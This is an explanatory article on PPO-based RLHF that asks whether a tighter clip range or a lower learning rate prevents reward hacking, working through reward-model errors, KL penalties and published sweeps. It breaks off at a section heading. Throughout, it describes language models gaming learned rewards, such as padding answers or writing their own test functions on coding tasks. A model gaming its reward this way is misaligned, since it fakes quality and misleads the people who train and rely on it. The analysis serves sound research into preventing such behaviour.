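# Clip Range and Learning Rate as Defences Against Reward Hacking in PPO-Based RLHF

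## How PPO trains a language model against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it late in training, once the model can already write fluent text. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how well people would like the answer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Many developers make this adjustment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

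PPO changes the language model in small steps, and the clip range and learning rate control their size. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to raise its score by exploiting them. Whether lowering the two settings helps prevent this depends on what each one limits and what that limit is measured against.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a standard three-stage pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. They trace it to OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

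OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model that predicts the next word of ordinary text, and fine-tuned it to imitate good answers that hired labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts. The result is the starting model for reinforcement learning.

For the reward model, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The usual way to turn such rankings into scores is a rule from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the difference between two scores to the chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

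P(people prefer answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal scores have an even predicted chance of being chosen by a labeller. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The choices are also noisy, as OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

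The reinforcement learning stage used no new human labels. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight times each, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO updated the fine-tuned model to raise the scores.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Here, the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses. The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for what developers care about, which is the quality of the answer. It is an imperfect substitute because the reward model has learned from a limited and noisy set of comparisons.

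Padding is a good running example. Suppose labellers often prefer the longer of two answers because it tends to be more complete. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to treat length as a sign of quality, which works reasonably well on answers like those in its training data. During PPO training, the policy will then come across responses that score well only because they are long. These responses restate the question, add unnecessary caveats and end by summarising what they have just said. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) is about length correlations in RLHF, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists response length among the quantities to monitor during PPO training.

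Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, without giving better answers. To detect it, researchers need a measure of quality that is not used in training, called the gold reward. It can come from human raters, a strong judge model, or a larger reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed gold reward model in place of human annotators to measure how far the proxy reward diverged from the gold reward.

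Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Papers differ on how it relates to reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the two terms interchangeably and calls the phenomenon an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising hard for a measure makes it a worse measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats overoptimisation as a special case of reward hacking. The second usage is more helpful because hacking can begin well before the gold reward falls. For example, a policy that raises its score by padding its answers, without making them better or worse, is already hacking the reward. The run enters overoptimisation when the padding makes the answer hard to find and the gold reward drops.

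### One round of PPO

PPO training is a loop. InstructGPT's run had about 500 rounds, each with 512 responses, and a round follows the sequence that Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on RLHF, sets out:

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts. The training program stores them together with the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or a piece of one). This snapshot of the model is the previous policy.
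2. The reward model gives each finished response one score. The program subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for having moved away from the starting model.
3. Another network, the value model or critic, supplies the expectation against which the program measures each token. How much better the token did than expected is its advantage.
4. The optimiser takes several gradient steps on the stored batch. Tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
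5. The updated model replaces the previous policy, the program discards the batch, and the loop starts again.

Advantages need some explaining, because the score arrives once, at the end of a response, while the update works token by token. The critic bridges the gap by predicting, at every point in the response, the total reward still to come. If its prediction jumps after a token, that token gets the credit:

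δ = r + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

V is the critic's prediction and r is the reward on the token itself, which before the end of the response is only the KL penalty. The standard method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the jumps from this token onward, shrinking each later one by another factor of, typically, 0.95. For example, the critic might predict 1.0 for an answer that is about to end. If the model starts another paragraph of filler instead, and long answers scored well in earlier batches, the prediction might rise to 1.4. The token that opened the paragraph then earns a credit of 0.4, which carries the reward model's error about length into the update. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to mean zero and standard deviation one, so an advantage of +1 marks a token that did one standard deviation better than the batch average.

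PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch because generating responses takes a lot of compute. This is called sample reuse. After the first step, the model being trained differs from the previous policy, which generated the responses. PPO corrects for this mismatch by weighting each token with its probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the previous policy. Every ratio is exactly 1 when a round's updates begin. A ratio of 1.25 means that the token has become 25% more likely since it was generated.

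### The clipped objective

Schulman and colleagues started from the plain product of ratio and advantage, A. Maximising that product with nothing to restrain it, they argue, leads to excessively large updates, because the optimiser can go on gaining by driving the ratios of good tokens ever higher. Their remedy is this objective, which PPO averages over all tokens in the batch and tries to maximise:

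min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The number ε is the clip range.

Take ε = 0.2 and a token whose ratio has reached 1.25. If its advantage is +1, the plain product is 1.25 and the clipped product is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, and it stays at 1.2 however much further the ratio climbs. The gradient is therefore zero, and for the rest of the round this token gives the optimiser no reason to make it likelier still. If the advantage is −1, the two products are −1.25 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.25, the plain product, which still varies with the ratio. The gradient remains and pushes the token's probability back down. That is the right behaviour, since a bad token has become more likely and the objective should go on correcting it. Ratios below 1 work as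 the mirror image:

| Advantage | Ratio | Plain product | Clipped product | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.20 | zero |
| −1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.20 | −1.25 | pushes the ratio down |
| +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | pushes the ratio up |
| −1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.80 | zero |

The clip removes the gradient only for tokens whose ratio has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. Schulman and colleagues describe this as removing an incentive. The objective is flat beyond the range, but updates made for other tokens can still push the ratio further out. Practitioners monitor the clip fraction, the share of tokens in a batch whose ratio lies outside the range. In Lambert's checklist, a fraction of 0% means that clipping never activates, and one above 50% means that the policy is changing too fast.

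The customary ε of 0.2 comes from experiments in 2017, when Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.76 for ε = 0.1, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3, and it fell to −0.39 without clipping. These results are good evidence that clipping helps keep learning stable, but they are not evidence about reward hacking in RLHF, because the simulator calculated the reward by a fixed formula and there was no learned reward model to exploit.

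### What the learning rate does

The clip range shapes the objective, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move in response to it. Under plain gradient ascent each step equals the learning rate times the gradient, so a steep objective produces a large step. InstructGPT's trainers used a different optimiser, Adam, and many later runs use its close variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient (m) and another of the squared gradient (v), and computes

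step = learning rate × m / √v

Adam divides by √v, which cancels the gradient's overall size. Multiplying the whole objective by ten therefore barely changes Adam's steps, whereas halving the learning rate halves them. According to *Adam* (2014), the learning rate approximately limits how far any one parameter moves in one step, and the step shrinks towards zero where successive gradients are noisy and disagree.

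The ceiling limits each step from the parameter's current value, so movement can add up over a run. InstructGPT's trainers split each batch into eight minibatches and took about 4,000 steps in total. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that many steps could move one parameter by up to 0.004 if they all pointed the same way, and a large model has billions of parameters moving at once. The learning rate limits how far the parameters move, but no simple formula converts that distance into a change in token probabilities, so its effect on what the model writes has to be measured.

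The two settings also overlap. If the steps are so small that no ratio leaves the clip range before the round ends, ε has no effect, and lowering it a little changes nothing. In the extreme case, the optimiser takes a single step on the whole batch. Every ratio is then 1 when the optimiser computes the gradient, so the clipping code can be removed, as Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One pass over the data does not guarantee this, because with several minibatches the model has already changed by the second one.

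Published settings for language models vary little in ε and much more in everything else. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and InstructGPT both used 0.2. So did *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which closely follows an earlier summarisation study, and the PPO runs in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026).

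| Source | Clip range ε | Policy learning rate | Passes over a batch | KL penalty weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, typical ranges | 0.1–0.2 | 1×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶ | 2–6 | 0.01–0.1 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.2 | – | 1 | 0.02 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 0.2 | 1% of the pretraining rate | 1, 2 or 4 | 0.001 |
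| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 0.2 | 3×10⁻⁶ | 4 | 0.05 |
| *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* | 0.2 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.05 at the start |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | 0.2 | 1×10⁻⁶ | – | 0.001 |

These learning rates are low. Schulman and colleagues trained their simulated robots at 3×10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 2024 figure, and the 2025 run used 2×10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning, a hundred times its own PPO rate. Lowering the learning rate as a defence against reward hacking therefore starts from a setting that practitioners had already cut a long way, mostly to keep training stable. Advice on sample reuse is mixed. Anthropic's researchers found that more passes over each batch, up to the four they tried, typically gave more stable results, while Lambert warns that beyond about six the batch no longer represents the model well enough to learn from.

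### Two reference points

The KL penalty is the part of RLHF that developers added with overoptimisation in mind, and InstructGPT's developers give that as its purpose. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. For each response the training program takes the logarithm of the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. The average of this quantity over the model's own responses is the KL divergence between the two models. The program multiplies it by a weight β and subtracts it from the score:

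reward = proxy score − β × log( p_current / p_start )

Because of the penalty, a response that the starting model would rarely have written needs a higher proxy score to be worth producing. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of response and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The clip and the KL penalty both use a ratio with the current model's probability in the numerator. The clip's denominator is the probability under the previous policy, which changes every round, whereas the penalty's is the probability under the starting model, which stays fixed throughout training.

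Changes that stay within PPO's clip range can add up over many rounds. Suppose that the starting model adds a filler paragraph to the end of a complete answer 1% of the time, and that PPO multiplies this probability by 1.2 in each round. The ratio then ends every round at the edge of the usual clip range, so the clip never cuts anything off. After 20 rounds the probability is about 38%. The ratio starts round 21 at 1 again, because the previous policy also pads 38% of the time, but the KL penalty still compares 38% with the starting model's 1%. The logarithm of that ratio is about 3.65 nats, so each decision to pad now reduces the reward by about 0.07 with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and by less than 0.004 with Anthropic's β of 0.001. If the extra paragraph raises the reward model's score by more than that, padding still increases the total reward.

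Policy drift is the growth, during training, of the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model. The KL penalty acts on drift directly and can even reverse it. In the runs of *A Long Way to Go*, which lasted 150 to 200 steps, the KL divergence usually fell during the second half of training as the penalty drew the policy back towards its starting point. The clip does not pull the policy back, because it does not use the starting model as a reference. A tight clip range or a low learning rate can slow drift, but neither depends on the KL divergence from the starting model.

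Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish the objective from the algorithm. The objective is to maximise expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and PPO is a practical way to approximate the solution. That solution depends on the reward model, β and the starting model, but not on the clip range ε or the learning rate.

The 2017 paper also contains a KL penalty, but it differs from the one used in RLHF. Schulman and colleagues tested it as an alternative to the clip, and it scored lower, at 0.62 to 0.74 on the same robotics tasks. It measured the distance from the previous policy, so its reference point moved every round, as the clip's does. The RLHF penalty measures the distance from the starting model. It also averages over the current model's choices rather than the previous policy's, and the training program subtracts it from the reward rather than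 from PPO's objective.

### PPO and its relatives in 2026

PPO is still used for RLHF, and Liu and colleagues count it among the most widely adopted methods. Much of the newer work on reinforcement learning for language models, especially for mathematics and other reasoning, uses related methods that drop the critic. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save the memory and computation that a critic needs. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective unchanged, with the previous policy in the denominator of the ratio.

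Some successors to PPO clip a different quantity. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio per response, a geometric average over its tokens, and Lambert's textbook lists its default clip range as 0.9997 to 1.0004. This range is numerically hundreds of times narrower than PPO's 0.8 to 1.2, but the two are not on the same scale because averaging over a long response evens out the swings of single tokens. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which algorithm it belongs to.

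Researchers have dropped the KL penalty more often than the clip. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes both in its GRPO objective, whereas *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the clip and omits the penalty. According to Lambert, many reasoning set-ups now switch the penalty off. Those runs usually take their reward from a program that checks whether the final answer is correct, so padding has less opportunity to raise the reward than it does with a learned reward model. Without the penalty, the objective has no term that refers to the starting model, and the clip is its only remaining limit on change.

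## The case that small updates reduce reward hacking

On this view, a policy that changes slowly is less likely to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A narrower clip range or a lower learning rate would then improve the final model's answers as well as keep training stable.

### How small steps could help

The reward model learned from comparisons between responses written by the starting model or similar models, so it scores text of that kind fairly well and other text less reliably. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that a reward model may overestimate responses unlike its training data, and PPO favours those responses because they score highly. In that paper's experiments, PPO against an ordinary reward model produced a much better policy with the KL penalty than without it. Distance from the starting model therefore matters, and small updates keep the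 policy close to it for more of the run, where the scores are more reliable.

The advantages are noisy as well. If a filler paragraph adds nothing on average, but the padded answers in one batch happen to be the good ones, a large step on that batch makes padding much more common. Ten steps on ten fresh batches, each a tenth as large, move the policy as far as one full-size step in any direction on which the batches agree. Random errors partly cancel across the ten batches, so they push the policy only about a third as far as they would in one full-size step (1/√10 ≈ 0.32).

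Averaging requires ten times as many responses, and it does not correct the reward model's bias. If the reward model overrates long answers, it does so in all ten batches, and the ten small steps add up to the same push towards padding.

Once a token's probability has risen to the edge of the clip range, raising it further doesn't increase PPO's objective until the policy has written new responses and the reward model has scored them. If a filler paragraph starts with a 1% chance of appearing and PPO raises that chance to the edge of the range every round, it doubles in about four rounds at ε = 0.2 and about seven at ε = 0.1. Each extra round brings fresh data that may correct a fluke, and gives developers another chance to measure the gold reward and stop the run near its peak.

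Some results fit this view. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* remarks that PPO's implicit limit on policy change leads to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty does. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested PPO at two learning rates on reasoning tasks and found that the higher rate raised accuracy faster but with larger swings, and that the policy became confident and stopped exploring earlier. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), response length stayed stable under a method with more gradual updates but grew under a competing method with faster updates.

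### The trust-region guarantee

PPO descends from a method with a mathematical guarantee behind it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues published the method in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), two years before PPO. A trust region is the neighbourhood of the current policy in which data from that policy still predicts the effect of a change. Their result puts a floor under the performance of a new policy:

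J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × KL_max(old, new)

J is the expected total reward. L is a forecast of J that uses only responses from the old policy. It equals the old policy's reward plus the average of probability ratio times advantage, the product that PPO clips. KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next-step choices in any situation. The constant C is 4γ × A_max / (1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest absolute advantage and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

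When the new policy equals the old one, both sides of the inequality equal J(old), so any change that raises the right-hand side above J(old) must improve J. For small steps, L grows roughly in proportion to the step, while the KL divergence grows with its square. With C = 10, a step with a predicted gain of 0.30 and a KL divergence of 0.01 has a guaranteed gain of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A step three times as long has a predicted gain of 0.90 but a KL divergence of about 0.09, so its guaranteed gain is about zero. A short enough step always has a positive guaranteed gain, provided L increases in that direction.

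PPO keeps the idea of small updates, but the proof does not apply to it. Clipping does not compute a KL divergence or strictly keep ratios inside the clip range. RLHF also usually uses γ = 1, which makes C infinite, so the bound in this form guarantees nothing.

Even where the theorem holds, J is only the reward used in training, which in RLHF is the proxy reward minus the KL penalty. If the theorem held in every round, the proxy would rise steadily, as it does during overoptimisation. If the reward model scored filler too highly, the theorem would guarantee steady progress towards more filler.

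Defenders of small updates can still make the narrower claim that a small update limits how far the average of any reward, including the gold reward, can fall in one round. If gold scores lie between −1 and 1, a round that changes the distribution over whole responses by a KL divergence of 0.01 can lower the average gold reward by at most √(2 × 0.01), or about 0.14. But quality can fall a little in each of many rounds, and the total loss depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point.

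Perhaps for this reason, recent textbooks use the term "trust region" for a different part of RLHF, the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this penalty the trust region of RLHF and warns that without it the policy can exploit the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes the KL term as a trust-region penalty, and says that clipping limits the size of an update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the problems caused by badly chosen settings. It lists instability for a clip range that is too high, catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities) for a learning rate that is too high, and reward hacking only for a KL penalty weight that is too low.

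### ODIN's sweep of PPO settings

The most direct test of the clip range as a defence appears to be *ODIN* (2024), by Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland. They expected a tight clip to help by stopping the policy from growing overconfident about responses that scored well.

They started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. They fitted a reward model to 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people had written and ranked, and ran PPO on 7,494 prompts. Every run made one pass over each batch and took 702 gradient steps, each on 32 responses. The grid had 324 combinations of settings, though they did not finish all the runs at the lowest KL weight.

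| Setting | Values | Effect on quality at a given length |
|---|---|---|
| Clip range ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Smaller was better by about 2.5 points; no clear order once reward clipping was on |
| Learning rate | 5×10⁻⁷, 1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ | Varied throughout, never isolated |
| KL penalty weight β | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | Larger β held length down but lowered the score; little effect with reward clipping |
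| Cap on the reward model's score | none, 4, 2 | The right cap helped near the starting length, after tuning |
| Responses per round | 32, 64, 256 | More was no better, and answers tended to be longer |

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the gold reward. It compared each model's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's, judging each pair in both orders to cancel its preference for one position. The win score is 50 + 100 × (share of wins − share of losses), so a model level with Vicuna scores 50. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so a model could win by padding its answers. To account for this, the team plotted every score against average answer length and compared the best score that each group of runs reached at each length.

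With no cap on the reward, a smaller ε raised the edge by about 2.5 points, which means that its runs reached higher quality at the same length. If a smaller ε had only slowed training, its runs would have ended nearer to Vicuna, with shorter answers and lower scores, but on the same edge as the others.

That 2.5-point gain is modest, a net difference of seven or eight wins on 300 prompts. If a model wins 40% of its comparisons and loses 30%, sampling error alone gives its score a standard error of nearly 5 points. Pooling many runs reduces this noise, but taking the best score at each length also favours lucky runs. A third of the grid could not respond to ε at all, because with 32 responses per round and steps of 32, each response is used for only one step and clipping has no effect. Any real effect of ε must come from the runs with 64 or 256 responses per round.

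The idle-clip runs pose another problem for this position. Near Vicuna's own answer length, they scored higher than the runs that reused older responses. The team had expected the opposite because it thought responses from an older policy would contain less hacking. One possible explanation is that the clip limits harm from stale data, and generating fresh responses for every step avoids that harm altogether. *Back to Basics* (2024) gives a further reason to expect little from ε in ordinary RLHF. In its experiments, the clip affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it slightly improved learning.

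With the reward cap on, scores improved overall, but the clip ranges no longer ranked in order, as both 0.1 and 0.4 beat 0.2. If tighter clipping steadily reduced hacking, 0.4 should have come last. The cap may already remove the extreme scores that a tight clip would otherwise restrain, or the differences may be mostly noise. Chen and colleagues concluded that tuning all the settings together gave the best results, but said they could offer no simple rule for doing it.

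Length is also a narrow measure of reward hacking. It can detect padding, but not a policy that has learned to flatter the reader or sound more certain than it should, and some longer answers are better answers. The runs were also short, at 702 steps against roughly 4,000 for InstructGPT, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a tight clip late in training.

### The gain from a two-headed reward model

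Chen and colleagues then left the PPO settings alone and rebuilt the reward model, so that it would stop paying for length. An ordinary reward model ends in one output, or head, which produces the score. Theirs, which they named ODIN, has two heads on the same network, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). During reward-model training the sum of the two must predict which answer people preferred, so the model as a whole can still use length where it helps. An extra loss sorts the information between the heads:

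|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

Minimising this loss drives the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. A further term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal, and normalising the weights stops the quality head from outputting zero. PPO then trains the policy on r_Q alone, without the length head.

The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where people had preferred the longer answer, but rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one. The new model was still wrong more often than right when the shorter answer was preferred, so part of the bias remained.

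Even so, the policies improved more than they had with any tuning. At average lengths of 210 tokens and above, PPO always scored higher with the two-headed model than with the ordinary one, even though the ordinary runs had reward caps, an explicit length penalty and a larger search budget. The two-headed model also led to higher scores with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. Eight college students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN-trained models, by a margin that grew with length.

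The repair requires developers to know which feature the reward model overrates, so it suits padding, which is easy to count, better than a flaw nobody has noticed. Others have kept working on the size of the reward instead. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) argues that very large rewards stop tracking true quality, and passes the score through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at the extremes, a smooth version of the cap in the 2024 sweep.

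### A looser clip that gave better summaries

A 2025 experiment that seems at first to count against tight clipping tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no reward model and generates no new responses. DPO trains the language model on stored pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other, with the starting model as its reference. Because the data never change, the model can drift away from them.

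Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiplied the loss on each pair by a weight:

weight = [p_current(preferred) / p_start(preferred)] × [p_current(rejected) / p_start(rejected)]

A pair that the current model would rarely write gets a weight near zero and stops influencing training. The average ratio fell during training, which worked like a built-in early stop. Because a few pairs can get very large weights, the team capped the weight at a value they also call ε.

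Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. A separate, larger reward model served as the gold reward and supplied the training preferences. Across three random seeds, a looser cap gave a larger KL divergence from the starting model and a higher win rate. The best setting, log ε = 1.0, won about 92% of comparisons and had the largest KL divergence. They caution that too loose a cap lets a handful of pairs dominate.

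The two methods use the same symbol for different mechanisms. PPO's clip limits how far a single token's probability can profitably move in one round. The DPO weight covers two whole responses, compares the current model with the fixed starting model, and sets how much a stored pair counts in training. Loosening its cap lets more of the data count fully. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about PPO's clip range. It does show, as measured by a gold reward, that more policy drift can come with better answers, so a setting that only reduces drift may also hold back real improvement.

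### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Most recent sweeps of ε come from mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, and they measure how much a tight clip lowers performance better than how well it prevents reward hacking. None of the runs described here used a learned reward model that the policy could exploit. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) trained two models with GRPO at ε = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the final training reward was 0.196, 0.467 and 0.514, so the customary ε of 0.2 gave less than half the reward of either larger value. On a smaller model the gap almost vanished (0.241, 0.268 and 0.263). In *ScRPO* (2025), lowering only the upper clip limit, from 1.27 to 1.2, reduced average accuracy by about one point. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), whose ε belongs to a different objective, found almost no difference between 0.05 and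 0.2.

For RLHF, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) swept PPO's learning rate on summarisation and dialogue, and found that a popular software library's default of 1.4×10⁻⁵ was a good choice throughout. It judged each setting by the reward that training maximises, so a run that had learned to exploit the reward model would have looked like a success.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results against reference summaries. They used RLOO, which drops the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt, but kept a clip range of 0.2 and four passes over each batch. Most runs replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied.

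At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs without a KL penalty soon overoptimised at every bonus size. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion model trained stably and beat its starting model. It did about as well without the bonus, so the improvement seems to come from the lower learning rate. The 6.9-billion model was also stable at 10⁻⁷. This is the best support for the small-updates view in recent work, because an outside judge confirmed the gain on the smallest model and the runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting model.

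The 2.8-billion-parameter model does not fit the pattern. It overoptimised at learning rates of 10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting model. Narrowing the clip range to 10⁻⁴ did not help. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the same model trained well at 10⁻⁶, twenty times the lowest rate that had failed. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration once and acknowledge that chance could explain why this middle-sized model behaved worse than the other two.

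Every run also lasted about one pass over the training prompts, so a model trained at 10⁻⁷ could change far less than one trained at 10⁻⁶, and a stable result could mean that hacking had not yet begun. The study did not extend the slow runs to check. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) assumes that a lower rate produces the same process at a slower speed. The paper fits a simulator to 325 GRPO runs on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as a test function that the model could write for itself, and uses it to predict when half of the model's attempts will be hacks. For a learning rate not used in those runs, the simulator scales each step's change in behaviour to match.

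## The case that small updates only delay reward hacking

On this view, what *SimHack* assumes about the learning rate holds for reward hacking in general, and for the clip range too.

The clip range ε and the learning rate η do not change which policy maximises RLHF's objective. If that policy exploits the reward model, a run with small updates moves towards the same exploit as a run with large ones, but takes longer to reach it.

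The argument therefore assumes that limiting how far the policy moves in each round does not limit how far it moves over the whole run, and that step size does not change where the run ends up.

### How limits on each round add up

Even if PPO's clip strictly kept every token's probability ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which it does not, small updates could compound into a large change. At ε = 0.05, a quarter of the customary value, a token's probability could rise by at most 5% per round. After 200 rounds, fewer than half of the roughly 500 in InstructGPT's run, it could be up to 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300, times its starting value. A token that began at one in 20,000 could then have a probability of about 0.86.

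Halving the clip range ε to 0.025 raises the number of rounds needed for the same growth to about 395. That number is ln(growth) / ln(1 + ε), and ln(1 + ε) is close to ε when ε is small, so halving ε roughly doubles the number of rounds.

The clip also applies to single tokens, whereas the reward model scores whole responses. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With a clip range of 5%, if all 200 tokens of a response end one round at the upper limit, a ratio of 1.05, the response becomes about 17,300 times as likely. This is the extreme case, since some tokens in any response have negative advantages. But even if only 20 tokens reach the limit and the others don't change, the response becomes 2.7 times as likely.

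These figures are the most a strict clip would permit. How close a run comes to them depends on the gradient.

### One exploit against one sound answer

The smallest model that shows the gradient at work has one prompt and two possible responses. The sound answer earns a proxy reward of 0 and the exploit, say a padded answer, earns 1. The exploit starts with probability p = 0.001. A single parameter z, its logit, controls the choice through p = σ(z). The expected proxy reward is then simply p, its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), and each training step does this:

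z ← z + η × p(1 − p)

The model uses the exact gradient, with no sampling noise, critic or Adam. Its η scales the update to a single logit, while the learning rate in a real run scales updates to billions of weights, so η = 1 here can't be compared with the 10⁻⁶ used there.

At the start the slope is only about 0.001, because the policy almost never writes the exploit and so has little to reinforce. As p grows, so does the slope. If the steps are treated as continuous, the number needed to bring the exploit to even odds is

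steps ≈ (1/η) × (o − 1/o + 2 ln o), where o = (1 − p₀) / p₀

p₀ is the starting probability of the exploit, and o is the starting odds against it, 999 to 1 here. The learning rate appears only in the factor at the front.

| Starting probability | Steps to reach 0.5 at η = 1 | Steps to reach 0.5 at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 25 | about 250 |
| 0.01 | about 108 | about 1,080 |
| 0.001 | about 1,013 | about 10,130 |

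The exploit stays rare for most of this time. It takes about 905 of the 1,013 steps to grow from 0.1% to 1% of responses, and only the last 13 to grow from 10% to 50%. A developer who inspected the model's answers halfway through the run would find the exploit in about one response in 500.

With a fresh batch for every step, a clip range of 0.2 never binds in either run. The exploit's probability grows fastest, in relative terms, when it is near one third, and even then a single step raises it by only about 15% at η = 1 and 1.5% at η = 0.1. A strict limit of 1% per step would not affect the first 900 or so steps, but it would lengthen the rest from 108 steps to about 390.

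Adding a KL penalty changes the destination as well. With the starting policy as reference, the slope becomes

p(1 − p) × [1 − β(z − z₀)]

where z₀ is the starting logit, about −6.9. Training comes to rest when the bracket reaches zero, at z = z₀ + 1/β. With β = 0.2 the exploit settles at a probability of about 0.13, and with β = 0.1 at about 0.96. The learning rate multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how soon the bracket reaches zero and drops out of the resting point.

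The resting point is very sensitive to β. In this example, halving β takes the exploit from appearing occasionally to appearing in nearly every answer. The shift in the logit is proportional to the reward gap, so a smaller gap produces a smaller shift. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an exploit that starts at 0.1% needs a reward advantage of only 0.14 points to reach 50%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer the higher-scoring of two answers separated by that gap about 53% of the time.

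### A law of motion for imperfect rewards

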